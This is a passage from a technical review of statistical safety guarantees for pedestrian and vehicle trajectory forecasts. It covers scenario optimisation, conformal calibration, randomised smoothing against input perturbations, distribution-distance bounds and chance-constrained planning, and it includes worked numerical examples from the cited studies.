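An ellipse in the plane has five free parameters, so the condition requires 78 scenarios at $\delta = \beta = 10\%$. An older formula requires 417. *Probabilistic Bounds on Vehicle Trajectory Prediction Using Scenario Approach* (Shen, Zhang and Raksincharoensak, 2020) applies the older formula to predicted vehicle positions. Its scenarios came from a simulated vehicle model, so the guarantee covers the model's behaviour and not that of real drivers.

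Chen, Rosolia and colleagues, in *Reactive motion planning with probabilistic safety guarantees* (2020), used recordings from a Californian highway. They summarised more than 140,000 three-second trajectory segments by 17 typical manoeuvres and trained a neural network to score which are possible in a given traffic situation. On held-out data, they then lowered the network's threshold for each manoeuvre until the predicted set of manoeuvres contained the true one in every case. With 15,946 held-out cases, their theorem bounds the probability of missing the true manoeuvre at 0.19% with 99% confidence, and they measured a miss rate of 0.093% on separate data. With 63,786 cases, they report a bound of 0.039% and a measured rate of 0.016%, although the theorem as stated gives a bound of about 0.048%.

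*Probabilistic Motion Planning and Prediction via Partitioned Scenario Replay* (De Groot, Sridharan and colleagues, 2024) uses recorded walks instead of a trained forecaster to predict pedestrians' motion. The robot stores the walks it observes and groups them by the walker's recent velocity. When it meets a pedestrian, it finds the matching group, aligns those walks with the pedestrian's current position and direction, and plans a route that avoids them all. Each group must contain enough walks to support the required guarantee. As the robot stores more walks, the groups become narrower and it has fewer irrelevant paths to avoid.

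De Groot and colleagues tested the method for 45 minutes on a wheeled robot that drove from corner to corner of a room while people walked across it. The robot started with no recorded walks. The settings were a collision probability of at most 25% over a three-second plan, $\beta = 1\%$ and a support of at most five walks, which required 101 scenarios. A convex problem would need only 43, but planning a route around people isn't convex, because the route may pass on either side. It therefore requires a more general theorem, which needs more data. They report that the robot navigated successfully around the pedestrians. The certificate is far weaker than this result, since a robot could collide on one plan in four and still meet the limit.

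The walks are also probably not independent. The robot saved a new walk every ten time steps, which is one second at most, while each walk lasted three seconds. Consecutive walks therefore shared most of their motion, and 101 of them carry less information than walks from 101 separate people would. Replayed walks had an average error of 0.33 m on an established pedestrian benchmark, compared with 0.17 m for the most accurate trained network tested. De Groot and colleagues attribute part of this gap to the safety guarantee, which requires including less likely paths. But the method is fast, taking 0.94 milliseconds to retrieve 528 walks for each of eight pedestrians, whereas a sampled forecast needs a run of the model for every path.

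### The methods side by side

Dietrich and colleagues compared the three methods on a simulated oscillator with chaotic motion, for which new samples take little computation to generate. They fitted an ellipse to 1,500 simulated end states by scenario optimisation, then certified it in 50 trials with new samples at $\beta = 10^{-9}$. For the holdout method, they kept the ellipse unchanged and counted the samples outside it. For the conformal method, they used the same count, moved the edge of the ellipse to the corresponding score, and calculated a bound for the new edge.

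The conformal bound was looser than the holdout bound, at 0.0280 against 0.0226 with 1,500 fresh samples and 0.0084 against 0.0073 with 15,000. The area of the ellipse was 19.5 with the holdout method and between 19.1 and 19.7 with the conformal method, so the ellipse was hardly any smaller despite the higher certified error. Much of the certified error in both methods comes from the very small $\beta$. Even if none of the 1,500 samples had been outside the ellipse, the certified error would have been 0.0137.

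The gap comes from the union bound over all $K+1$ possible counts, which divides $\beta$ among them. The conformal method needs this bound because the data determine $k$ and may select a count whose statement is false. The holdout method doesn't have to divide $\beta$ because its region is fixed.

Dividing $\beta$ by 1,501 is much more cautious than this experiment requires. Let $V$ be the probability that a sample falls outside the original ellipse, and let $b_k$ be the certified error for a count of $k$ without the division. The method picks a false statement about $k$ only if exactly $k$ samples fall outside the ellipse and none fall in a strip just inside its edge that holds $b_k - V$ of the probability. The chance of this is

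$$\binom{K}{k}V^k(1-b_k)^{K-k} \le \beta\left(\frac{V}{b_k}\right)^k.$$

The holdout results imply that $V$ is about 0.35%. With 1,500 samples, summing the right-hand side over all counts then gives less than $1.3\beta$. So nearly all the difference between 0.0226 and 0.0280 comes from the proof rather than the conformal method. But an engineer doesn't know $V$ and would need a version of this sum that holds for every possible value of $V$.

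Dietrich and colleagues also conclude that conformal prediction needs more data than the other methods. They calculate that it needs 72,347 samples to keep coverage within half a percentage point of 95%, above or below, at $\beta = 10^{-9}$. At the same $\beta$, 405 samples are enough to guarantee at least 95% coverage, though the region may then be much larger than necessary.

The same distinction explains their comparison on 1,047 samples. The conformal method reduced the area of the ellipse by 3.2, and scenario optimisation by only 0.2. But the conformal region provided 95% coverage on average and left out 51 samples, while the scenario region provided at least 95% coverage with $\beta = 10^{-9}$ and left out 6. For a single adjustable threshold, the exact two-layer conditions of the two methods are identical, and they allow 15 samples outside. The scenario method left out only 6 because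 Dietrich and colleagues calculated the allowed number with a simpler, more cautious formula.

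## Bounds on how far input errors can move a forecast

A region calibrated on recordings allows only for the kinds of input error that the recordings contain. A degraded sensor, or a road user who moves to mislead the car, can produce other errors, and some forecasters react strongly to them. In *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) searched for the most misleading small changes to the past paths of vehicles entering German roundabouts, while keeping the paths drivable. With changes limited to 0.25 m, the average error of the neural network Trajectron++ rose from 0.116 m to 4.989 m. Another network, ADAPT, was less accurate on the unchanged paths, but its error rose only from 0.537 m to 0.655 m.

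The search used the networks' own gradients, so ordinary sensor noise would rarely do as much damage. But a certificate against input errors has to hold for the worst change of a given size.

### Forecasts from noisy copies

Randomised smoothing, a technique developed for image classifiers, turns any forecaster into a steadier one with a provable limit on its sensitivity. The program takes three steps:

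1. It makes $n$ copies of the observed path $X$ and adds independent Gaussian noise, with standard deviation $\sigma$, to every coordinate of every copy.
2. It runs the original forecaster $f$ on each copy.
3. It combines the $n$ outputs into one forecast, for example by taking their mean or median.

Suppose an error $r$ changes the observed path to $X + r$. The cloud of noisy copies moves by $r$ but keeps its shape, and the old and new clouds largely overlap. The share of copies that lead to any particular kind of output therefore can't change much.

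Let $p$ be the share of copies for which the forecast ends in the road. The share changes most if a flat boundary, perpendicular to the shift, separates these copies from the rest. The centre of the cloud is then $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ standard deviations inside the boundary, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. A shift of size $R$ changes this distance by $R/\sigma$. For every error of size at most $R$, the new share $p'$ satisfies

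$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \tfrac{R}{\sigma}\right) \le p' \le \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) + \tfrac{R}{\sigma}\right).$$

With $\sigma = 0.2$ m and $R = 0.1$ m, a share of 50% can change to anything between 31% and 69%, and a share of 90% to anything between 78% and 96%. The added noise is Gaussian, but the error $r$ can have any form.

$R$, called the certified radius, limits the length of the whole error vector, which includes the error in every observed position. For a path of nine positions, a radius of 0.1 m allows an error of 10 cm in one position, or 3.3 cm in each of the nine. Safaei's phone could misplace a pedestrian by nearly 9 m, far more than this radius allows.

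### The median and the mean

Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction*, applied this technique to pedestrian forecasts and compared two ways of combining the outputs. The median method comes from Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, who used it to certify the positions of boxes around objects in images. Let $q_p(X)$ be the value that a share $p$ of the outputs do not exceed, for one coordinate of the forecast. The smoothed forecast is the median, $\tilde f(X) = q_{0.5}(X)$, and for every error of size at most $R$,

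$$q_{\Phi(-R/\sigma)}(X) \;\le\; \tilde f(X+r) \;\le\; q_{\Phi(R/\sigma)}(X).$$

This follows from the bound on shares. With the same $\sigma$ and $R$, 69% of the outputs for $X$ are at or below the 69th percentile. After the error, at least 50% still are, so the new median can't be above that value. The 31st percentile is a lower limit for the same reason. Applying these limits to both coordinates gives a box for each future moment.

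The mean requires outputs with a known range, from $l$ to $u$. With $\tilde f(X)$ now the mean output and $\eta(X) = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\big(\frac{\tilde f(X)-l}{u-l}\big)$, the limits are

$$l + (u-l)\,\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{\eta(X)-R}{\sigma}\right) \le \tilde f(X+r) \le l + (u-l)\,\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{\eta(X)+R}{\sigma}\right).$$

A predicted position has no natural range, so Bahari and colleagues run the forecaster on all the training data, record the smallest and largest value of each output coordinate, and clamp later outputs to that range. The guarantee then applies to the clamped forecaster, which can't predict a position outside the range even if a person moves there.

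The mean's limits depend on the whole range of possible outputs, even when the outputs agree closely. If one coordinate can lie between −5 m and 5 m and the mean is 0, the limits are −1.9 m and 1.9 m. If the outputs are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.3 m, the median's limits are −0.15 m and 0.15 m. The median also gave considerably smaller boxes in the experiments.

### Removing the noise again

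Adding noise to a path makes it harder to forecast from. Bahari and colleagues therefore put a denoiser, a small diffusion model, before the forecaster. The proof still holds because it treats the denoiser and the forecaster together as one function $f$.

The denoiser reduced the half-diagonal of the last box from 1.20 m to 0.78 m at a final error of 1.2 m. A diffusion model may not be needed for this. When Bahari and colleagues added 0.24 m of noise, their denoiser reduced it to 0.14 m, and a Wiener filter, a classical statistical method, reduced it to 0.16 m.

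Some forecasters return several possible paths. Bahari and colleagues treat $k$ paths as one long list of coordinates and put boxes around all of them. This works well if each place in the list always stands for the same behaviour. If the third path turns left for some noisy copies and right for others, the bounds are still valid, but the box must be large and the median may be a path nobody would take.

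### What the boxes cost in accuracy

Bahari and colleagues tested four forecasters on Trajnet++, a benchmark of pedestrian recordings from three datasets. Each forecaster took nine positions as input and predicted the next twelve, up to 4.8 seconds ahead. The tests used 100 noisy copies, a radius of 0.1 m and values of $\sigma$ between 0.08 m and 0.4 m. The researchers measured the usual final error and also the distance from the person's true final position to the farthest point of the last box, which is the worst final error that any permitted input change could cause. They also counted how often a neighbouring pedestrian was inside the boxes. The table shows their results with the median.

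| Forecaster | Final error, original | Final error, smoothed | Certified worst final error | Forecast path hits a neighbour (smoothed) | Neighbour inside the boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social-Force (hand-written rules) | 1.25 m | 1.26 m | 2.27 m | 8.0% | 46% |
| D-Pool | 1.14 m | 1.23 m | 2.00 m | 9.0% | 49% |
| AutoBot | 1.14 m | 1.17 m | 2.05 m | 9.3% | 53% |
| EqMotion | 1.12 m | 1.14 m | 2.07 m | 10.6% | 57% |

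Smoothing increased the ordinary error by 1% to 8%. EqMotion was the most accurate forecaster, but D-Pool had the lowest certified worst error. The boxes seem too large for dense crowds, because about half of them overlap with a neighbour's path (last column).

A larger $\sigma$ gives smaller boxes. At $\sigma = 0.08$ m they extend from the 11th to the 89th percentile of the outputs, and at 0.4 m only from the 40th to the 60th. But noise of 0.4 m is nearly as large as the distance a pedestrian walks between two observations, so the copies give the forecaster little useful information. As $\sigma$ grows without limit, the smoothed forecast stops depending on the input.

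With 20 paths per forecast, EqMotion's final error fell to 0.39 m and the certified worst error to 1.38 m. Both figures are for the best of the 20 paths, which a car cannot identify in advance because the selection compares the boxes with what the person did.

As a check, Bahari and colleagues attacked the original EqMotion with input changes of at most 0.1 m. The supplement to *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction* reports that the final error rose from 1.12 m to 1.73 m on part of the benchmark, while the certified worst error of the smoothed version was 1.87 m. If the smoothed version's boxes are correct, no attack within the radius can push its error beyond 1.87 m, whereas a stronger attack might push the original's error beyond 1.73 m. The comparison doesn't show that smoothing lowers the worst error, since 1.87 m is the larger number.

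Schumann and colleagues measured the effect of smoothing on attacks without computing certificates. With $\sigma = 0.25$ m and 20 copies, Trajectron++'s error under attack at the roundabouts fell from 4.989 m to 1.405 m, but its error on unchanged inputs rose from 0.116 m to 0.341 m. When they added the noise to accelerations and steering and also trained the network on noisy inputs, the error was 0.487 m under attack and 0.376 m on unchanged inputs. Without the retraining, the same kind of noise at their largest level raised the error under attack to 10.604 m.

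### Whether 100 copies are enough

The formulas for the boxes use the exact percentiles of the outputs, but a program can only estimate these from its random copies. Bahari and colleagues criticise an earlier method, TrajPAC, because its guarantee is only probabilistic, but their own algorithm calculates the limits directly from 100 copies, with no correction for sampling error and no stated $\beta$.

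With $\sigma = 0.2$ m and $R = 0.1$ m, the natural estimate of the upper limit is the 70th smallest of the 100 outputs. In 47% of runs, this estimate is below the true limit, which is the 69th percentile. If the outputs are roughly Gaussian, the estimate is typically off by about a quarter of the distance between the median and the limit.

Chiang and colleagues had already included the necessary correction in 2020. They use the binomial distribution to choose an output far enough from the median that the limit fails with at most a chosen probability. A forecast of twelve positions has 48 limits, and for all of them to hold together at $\beta = 0.001$, each may fail with a probability of at most 0.001/48. With 100 copies, the program then has to use the 88th smallest output instead of the 70th, which more than doubles the width of the box. With 1,000 copies, it can use the 751st, and the box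 is only about a third wider than the uncorrected one. The published boxes are therefore good estimates but not yet certificates, and 100 copies are too few to make tight certificates.

The corrected limits would apply to the median over all possible noise. A car uses the median from a finite number of noisy copies, which varies from run to run, so the limits need an additional margin.

### TrajRS and the certified radius

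*TrajRS* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) fixes a tolerance for the forecast and calculates how large the input error may be, rather than fixing the input error and calculating how far the forecast can move. A predicted path is safe if its average distance from the person's true future path is at most $s$ (the paper also covers the distance at the final moment). For a forecaster that returns 20 paths, a noisy copy of the input counts as safe if at least one of the 20 is safe. A stricter version requires every path the forecaster could return to be safe.

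Let $p$ be the probability that a noisy copy is safe. By the bound on shares, an input error of size $R$ can lower it to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - R/\sigma)$ at worst. This equals one half when

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

so for any error up to that size, at least half of the noisy copies remain safe. The program doesn't know $p$. It counts the safe copies and replaces $p$ with a Clopper–Pearson lower limit, the binomial limit used earlier for sampled risks. If the limit is one half or less, the program returns "cannot certify". It returns the same answer if the path it has chosen to represent the forecast is more than $s$ from the true one.

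Zhang and colleagues thus account for the sampling error that Bahari and colleagues leave out. This puts a ceiling on the radius. Even if all $n$ copies are safe, the lower limit is only $\beta^{1/n}$, which at $\beta = 0.001$ gives the following values:

| Noisy copies, all safe | Lower limit on $p$ | Largest certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.3% | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 99.93% | 3.20σ |
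| 1,000,000 | 99.9993% | 4.35σ |

Increasing the number of copies from 10,000 to a million extends the radius by only about a third. A larger $\sigma$ also extends it, but makes the forecasts worse.

For the best-of-20 version, Zhang and colleagues used 10,000 copies of each of 500 recorded cases per dataset. On ETH/UCY, a standard pedestrian benchmark, they set $s$ to 2 m. Smoothing reduced the average error of Trajectron++ from 0.29 m to between 0.26 m and 0.28 m, but at the largest noise level it raised the error of another network, MemoNet, from 0.21 m to 0.59 m. Zhang and colleagues attribute the improvements in accuracy to the clustering step, which condenses the outputs for all the copies into 20 representative paths.

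For the stricter version, the paper reports radii for a few individual trajectories. On a scene outside a hotel with $\sigma = 0.3$ m and 1,000 copies, Trajectron++ and the diffusion model MID both had a radius of 0.73 m, at $s = 2$ m and at $s = 5$ m. MemoNet could not be certified at $s = 2$ m and had a radius of 0.17 m at $s = 3$ m. If the program splits $\beta$ between a lower and an upper limit, 0.73 m, or $2.43\sigma$, is the largest radius that 1,000 copies can certify. In that case, all 1,000 copies passed for both Trajectron++ and MID, and their shared radius reflects the number of copies more than any difference between the networks.

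The stricter test also accepts a noisy copy when slightly fewer than "all paths" are safe. The program draws 1,000 paths for each copy and passes the copy if they are enough to show that at least 99% of the possible paths are safe. Up to one copy in a thousand may pass by chance without meeting this threshold. Subtracting 0.1 percentage points from the limit on $p$ would correct for this and reduce the radius from 0.73 m to about 0.71 m.

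### How much a TrajRS radius guarantees

The radius limits the combined error in everyone's observed paths, whereas the definition of robustness that Zhang and colleagues start from allows an error of that size in each person's path. With four people, a total of 0.73 m leaves 0.37 m for each path. Spread over eight observed positions, that is 13 cm each.

The theorem also applies to the majority of noisy copies, not to the path the program returns. The program checks the path it returns for the original input. For a changed input, it would return a different path, and the theorem does not show that that path is within $s$ of the truth.

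A tolerance of 2 m is generous as well. Suppose the forecast is that a pedestrian will stay at the kerb, but after two seconds she starts to cross at 1.4 m/s. After 4.8 seconds she is 3.9 m into the road, but her average distance from the forecast over the twelve time steps is only 1.3 m, so the forecast counts as safe.

Finally, calculating the radius requires the true future path. Engineers can use the radius to compare forecasters on recordings, but a car can't calculate it while driving. It could calculate the boxes of Bahari and colleagues, which need only the observed path.

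### When the copies disagree

Both the mean and the median work poorly when different copies lead to different forecast behaviours. Suppose $R/\sigma = 0.5$ and the forecast is that the person crosses the road for 45% of the copies and stays on the pavement for 55%. An input error within the radius could make crossing the majority forecast, so the median's box must extend from the pavement to the far side of the road. The mean is a position in the middle of the road, which matches neither forecast.

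*Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (Figueiredo, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2026) keeps the behaviours separate. Its program groups the outputs into clusters, discards outliers, averages within each cluster, and returns one of the averages at random, with probability proportional to its cluster's size. The certificate is a set of separate boxes and a lower limit on the probability that the returned path lies in one of them. It holds for every input change up to the radius.

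This guarantee has two explicit layers. The program uses one batch of samples to place the boxes and a fresh batch to count how many outputs fall inside. With $M$ clusters it needs $3M$ Clopper–Pearson limits, so it sets the failure probability of each to $\beta/(3M)$. The theorem also covers the randomness of a forecast made from a finite number of copies, which the limits on the median do not. But the original and changed inputs must use the same division into clusters, so the theorem would not apply to a program that forms new clusters after every measurement.

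A test of the method used recordings from a driving simulator, in which a driver either turns left in front of an oncoming car or waits. The oncoming car drove on if the forecast gave at least a 95% chance of waiting. Both vehicles went in 2.5% of 200 cases with the clustered forecast, 7.5% with the plain average and 16.5% with an average that discards outliers. Averaging had made the forecasts too certain. The 2.5% figure partly reflects caution, though, and a car that never drove on would score 0%. Judging the benefit would also require knowing how often each method made the car wait unnecessarily.

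### Combining the box with a calibrated region

A box from randomised smoothing limits how far the forecast can move, but not how far the person can be from the forecast. In one comparison, smoothed EqMotion had an average final error of 1.13 m, while the half-diagonal of its last box averaged 0.99 m. Many people therefore probably ended up outside their boxes, even though the certificate could be correct in all of those cases.

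An engineer can add the missing part from recorded paths. Suppose she calibrates the smoothed forecaster on ordinary recordings and finds that a radius of 1.4 m gives 95% coverage. On the road, the car observes a disturbed path that differs from the undisturbed one by at most $R$, so the box calculated from the disturbed path also contains the forecast that the undisturbed path would have produced. If she extends the box by 1.4 m in every direction, the enlarged region contains the person with the same 95% coverage, as long as the box is correct. If the box comes from random copies and is wrong with probability $\beta$, the chance that the person is outside the region is at most $5\% + \beta$. If the box has a half-diagonal of 1 m, the region can reach 2.4 m from the box's centre, so for a pedestrian at the kerb it could include most of the nearest lane.

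## From a bounded forecast to the risk of an action

A planner compares actions by their risk, so any bound on a forecast has to be converted into a bound on the probability of collision. Every kind of bound can be converted, but some add far more to the computed risk than others. Choosing among actions causes another problem, because the action that looks safest in a test is often one whose risk the test has underestimated.

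### Converting a bound on the forecast

Let $Q$ be the forecast distribution over whole paths, $P$ the true one, and $A$ the set of paths that meet the car's footprint. By the definition of total variation distance,

$$P(A) \le Q(A) + d_{TV}(P,Q).$$

If the forecast gives a risk of 1% and its distance from the truth is at most 0.02, the true risk is at most 3%. Separate maps for twelve moments are much less useful, because the planner has to add up twelve overlap probabilities. Even if each map is within 0.02 of the truth, the errors can add up to 24 percentage points.

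A Wasserstein bound also needs a safety margin. Figueiredo and colleagues work with a family of distances,

$$W_\rho(P,Q) = \big(\inf\, \mathbb{E}\,\|X-Y\|^\rho\big)^{1/\rho},$$

where $X$ comes from the forecast, $Y$ from the true distribution, and the infimum runs over all ways of pairing them. Setting $\rho = 1$ gives the average distance, and $\rho = 2$ gives the root mean square distance. Now suppose the true position $Y$ is inside the footprint. Then either the forecast position $X$ is less than $r$ from the footprint, or the two positions are at least $r$ apart. By Markov's inequality, the second case has a probability of at most $(W_\rho/r)^\rho$. Therefore

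$$P(A) \le Q(A_r) + \left(\frac{W_\rho}{r}\right)^{\rho},$$

where $A_r$ is the footprint with a margin of $r$ on every side. The argument also works for whole paths if the distance between two paths is their largest gap at any moment.

The table shows the margin that a bound of 0.05 m requires.

| Risk added by the bound | Margin if $W_1 \le 0.05$ m | Margin if $W_2 \le 0.05$ m |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | 0.5 m | 0.16 m |
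| 1 percentage point | 5 m | 0.5 m |
| 0.1 percentage points | 50 m | 1.6 m |

With a margin of half a metre, the bound therefore adds 10 percentage points for $\rho = 1$ and 1 percentage point for $\rho = 2$. The 10-point increase can actually occur, because moving 10% of the probability by half a metre gives an average distance of exactly 0.05 m, and all of that 10% could end up in front of the car. A root mean square distance of 0.05 m is a stronger guarantee because it limits rare large errors more tightly.

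The conversion is simpler for a region. A plan that is fixed in advance and stays clear of a region with coverage $1-\delta$ has a risk of at most $\delta$. With several people, the bound is the sum of the failure probabilities, so a plan that avoids the 95% regions of three pedestrians has a risk of at most 15%.

Randomised smoothing limits how much an input error can change the share of noisy copies of the input that produce a given result. The planner can apply this limit to the share whose forecast path hits the car. With noise of 0.2 m and an input error of at most 0.1 m, a share of 1% can rise to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(0.01) + 0.5)$, or 3.4%, which is a small change in percentage points but more than triples the risk.

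### Adding the chance of a false bound

When a planner uses a two-layer guarantee once to approve an action, the overall probability of collision is at most $\delta + \beta$, because in the worst case every false bound leads to a collision.

This sum can be very conservative. With 199 calibration recordings and $\delta = \beta = 5\%$, the sum is 10%. The two-layer guarantee used the 195th smallest error as the radius, and by the rank argument, a new pedestrian's error exceeds that radius with a probability of only 5/200, or 2.5%.

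The rule also guarantees little for a fleet that keeps one calibration set for years. The bound $\delta + \beta$ still holds for each decision on average over possible calibration sets, but that average is little help if the fleet's own set is an unlucky one.

### A budget for the crossing

At the crossing, 10 of 1,000 sampled paths hit a car that keeps its speed, which gave an upper limit of 1.8% on the model's risk. Suppose the model's distribution over paths is within 2 percentage points of the true distribution in total variation. If the 1.8% limit holds, the real risk is at most 1.8% + 2% = 3.8%. A planner with a risk threshold of 4% would therefore drive on.

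The sampled limit is false with probability at most 2.5%, half of the 5% for the two-sided interval. The overall probability that the car drives on and collides is therefore at most 4% + 2.5% = 6.5%. The sum has to use the planner's fixed limit of 4%, not the 3.8% from this run, since an unusually low result may be low because the bound is false.

Lowering $\beta$ to 0.1% raises the sampled limit for 10 hits to 2.4% and the total to 4.4%, so the car would now brake under a limit of 4%. With a limit of 4.5%, it would drive on, and the overall probability would be at most 4.6%. The much smaller $\beta$ therefore raises the sampled limit by 0.6 points and lowers the overall bound by 2.4 points.

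More sampling could reduce the 1.8% further, but not the 2 points of assumed model error. If the model gives people at a kerb a 2% chance of stepping out and 10% of them do, the actual model error is at least 8 points.

### What recordings can certify about the model

Hore and Barber (2026), in *Distribution-free certificate of similarity between distributions with blurred total variation distance*, prove that for continuous distributions, the assumed 2 points cannot be replaced with a figure calculated from recordings without further assumptions. Any upper bound on total variation that is valid for all distributions must equal 1, the largest possible value, with probability at least $1-\beta$, even if the two distributions are identical and however many samples there are.

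To see why, suppose engineers have 1,000 recorded positions and a forecast with a smooth density that exactly matches the true distribution. Draw a billion points at random from that distribution, and imagine a second world in which pedestrians can stand only on those points. In 1,000 recordings from the second world, the chance of seeing any point twice is about 0.05%, so the recordings from the two worlds look alike. But in the second world the total variation distance from the forecast is 1, because a smooth density gives no probability to a finite set of points. A valid procedure has to return 1 there, so it will usually return 1 in the first world too, even though the forecast is perfect.

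The frequency of one fixed event is much easier to bound than total variation, which covers all events at once, including the risk of every possible plan. Suppose engineers take 1,000 independent recordings of people at comparable crossings, and 10 of those people would have met the footprint of a car that kept its speed. The binomial limit on the real frequency is again 1.8%, but it now applies to people instead of the model, so the engineers don't need to assume a model error. However, this frequency is an average over everyone at such crossings, and it ignores which way this pedestrian is walking, which was the reason for making a forecast.

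Dividing the ground into cells makes the problem finite but doesn't make it easy. According to results that Hore and Barber cite, testing whether two distributions over $K$ outcomes are identical or differ by a set amount takes on the order of $K^{2/3}$ samples, and estimating the distance between them takes more than $K/\log K$. One of Safaei's maps has 16,384 cells, so $K^{2/3}$ is about 650. There are around $10^{50}$ paths through twelve such maps, although most are physically impossible. *Learning discrete distributions with infinite support* (2020) notes that with infinitely many outcomes, no fixed sample size is enough for every distribution, but it gives a bound for discrete distributions that can be calculated from the sample.

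Hore and Barber's own solution is to blur both distributions by adding the same random noise, of size $h$, to samples from each, and then take the total variation distance between the results. Blurring removes the fine detail that separated the two worlds above, so recordings can give a valid upper bound below 1.

To bound the probability of a collision, the planner needs a margin. With Gaussian noise of 0.1 m in each direction, a person inside the footprint has a 99.97% chance of still being within 0.4 m of it after blurring. The planner can therefore calculate the probability that the blurred forecast falls within 0.4 m of the footprint, add the certified distance, and divide by 0.9997. This looks more practical than a Wasserstein bound, which may need a margin of several metres. Hore and Barber warn that the bounds can become weak when there are many dimensions and few samples, though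 blurred distance depends mainly on how many dimensions the data occupy. A path of twelve positions has 24 coordinates, but people walk smoothly, so their paths probably occupy far fewer dimensions.

### Chance constraints with estimated means and covariances

Many planners avoid comparing whole distributions by assuming a Gaussian, so they need only its mean and covariance. They then search for the best plan under a chance constraint, which limits the probability of collision to some $\epsilon$. In practice, they have to estimate both the mean and covariance from samples. *Trajectory Planning Under Environmental Uncertainty With Finite-Sample Safety Guarantees* (Lefkopoulos and Kamgarpour, 2021) shows what goes wrong if a planner treats these estimates as exact.

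Suppose a robot has to stop beyond the uncertain edge of an obstacle with a probability of at least 99%. If the edge is Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the nearest allowed stopping point is $\mu + 2.33\sigma$. If the robot uses the average of its samples instead of $\mu$, that average is too low half of the time, and the stopping point then violates the 99% requirement. More samples don't make this happen less often.

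More samples make the violations smaller. If the average is one standard error too low, the probability of failure rises from 1% to 2.2% with ten samples, but only to 1.09% with 1,000. The 50% violation rate is therefore less alarming than it sounds, but it still means that the bound is not guaranteed to hold.

Lefkopoulos and Kamgarpour add a correction for each estimate. They describe an obstacle by its faces, each a line with uncertain coefficients $d$. For a robot at $x$, the signed distance to a face is proportional to $d^\top\tilde x$, where $\tilde x$ is $x$ with a 1 appended. With estimates $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\Sigma$ of the mean and covariance of $d$, the tightened constraint is

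$$\hat\mu^\top \tilde x \;\ge\; z_\epsilon\sqrt{1+r_2}\,\sqrt{\tilde x^\top\hat\Sigma\,\tilde x} \;+\; r_1\|\tilde x\|,$$

where $z_\epsilon$ is the number of standard deviations required, 2.33 for $\epsilon = 1\%$. The term $r_1$ limits the error in the mean, and $r_2$ limits the relative error in the variance. Each limit is false with a probability of at most $\beta$, and both shrink to zero as the number of samples grows. For $N$ time steps and $N_o$ obstacles, their theorem says that the plan satisfies the original chance constraint with a probability of at least $1 - 2\beta N N_o$. Ten steps, five obstacles and $\beta = 10^{-5}$ give 99.9%.

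In one simulation, a robot had ten seconds to drive round two walls whose positions were uncertain, with at most a 5% chance of collision. Lefkopoulos and Kamgarpour repeated it 100 times with 1,259 samples each and tested the plans on 100,000 new wall positions. Plans made with the exact mean and covariance failed about 4.8% of the time. Tightened plans failed 1% to 2% of the time and took a slightly wider route. Scenario optimisation, which requires a plan that avoids every sampled wall, failed up to 1% of the time and ended farthest from the target. Its optimisation problem had 25,292 constraints, compared with 132 for the tightened problem.

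The Gaussian assumption accounts for much of the tightened constraint's efficiency. If a planner knows only the mean and standard deviation, the one-sided Chebyshev inequality requires a distance of 9.95 standard deviations to guarantee a failure probability of at most 1%. *Worst-Case Probability Bounds for Finite-Horizon Safety under Moment Uncertainty* (Loureiro and Cunis, 2026) extends this weaker assumption to moving systems. It assumes that only some moments of the starting state, or intervals for them, are known, and calculates an upper bound on the probability that the system enters an unsafe region at any time within the horizon. Such a bound may be worth its extra caution for a pedestrian at a kerb, because a single Gaussian poorly describes someone who will either wait or cross.

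### The best-looking of many actions

All the sampled bounds above apply to an action chosen before sampling. Suppose instead that a planner considers 100 actions, each with a true risk of exactly 1%, and tests each on its own 300 sampled paths. A given action shows no collision with a probability of $0.99^{300}$, or 4.9%. The chance that at least one of the 100 shows no collision is

$$1 - (1 - 0.049)^{100} \approx 99\%.$$

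The planner picks such an action, applies the formula for 300 paths without a hit, and certifies a risk below 1% at $\beta = 0.05$. The calculation is correct for each action separately, but the planner's procedure returns a false bound 99% of the time. With 15 actions, it would still return one 53% of the time.

The error matters little in this example, because the certified limit is only just below the true risk of 1%. But if every action had a risk of 2%, the planner would still certify one of them as below 1% in about 21% of runs.

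Using the same 300 paths for all the actions may not reduce the chance of a false bound. That chance stays near 99% if different paths endanger each action, but falls towards 4.9% if the actions mostly collide with the same sampled paths, as they will when they differ only a little in speed.

The tightened chance constraints have a milder form of the same problem. The limit $r_2$ on the variance holds for a position $\tilde x$ chosen before sampling, but the planner chooses $\tilde x$ after seeing $\hat\Sigma$, so it can favour positions where the estimated variance is too low. With 1,259 samples, three coefficients and a failure probability of 0.1%, the published formula increases the standard deviations by 7%, while a standard bound that holds for all positions at once increases them by 18%. The planner also chooses which face of an obstacle to stay behind, so $\beta$ should be divided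 among all the faces, not only the chosen ones. In the simulation with two walls, the failure rate was 1% to 2%, below the 5% limit despite both omissions.

### Bounds for every candidate, or a second test

One remedy is to make the bound hold for all candidates at once. By the union bound, splitting a total $\beta$ of 0.05 equally among 100 actions gives each a $\beta$ of 0.0005. Certifying that an action's collision probability is below 1% then requires 757 paths without a collision, compared with 299 for an action chosen in advance. The union bound doesn't require the tests to be independent, so the same 757 paths can be used to test all 100 actions. The increase is modest, but this method requires a finite list of candidates.

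A calibrated region around a person covers every plan that keeps the car outside it, because a collision would require the person to leave the region. Whichever of these plans the car chooses, the overall probability of collision is at most $\delta$, provided the person's movement doesn't depend on the plan. This guarantee no longer holds if the planner has regions from several forecasters and uses whichever one leaves room for its preferred plan. The region is also larger than necessary, because calibration treats a person who unexpectedly walks away from the road the same as one who walks into it.

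When the error depends on the plan, a region has to cover the error from the worst plan. Natraj and colleagues do this for a robot whose own motion differs from its model. They score each calibration problem by the largest deviation over all plans that would succeed under the model, and use the resulting radius to shrink the free space and the goal. The planner solves fewer problems when the radius is larger.

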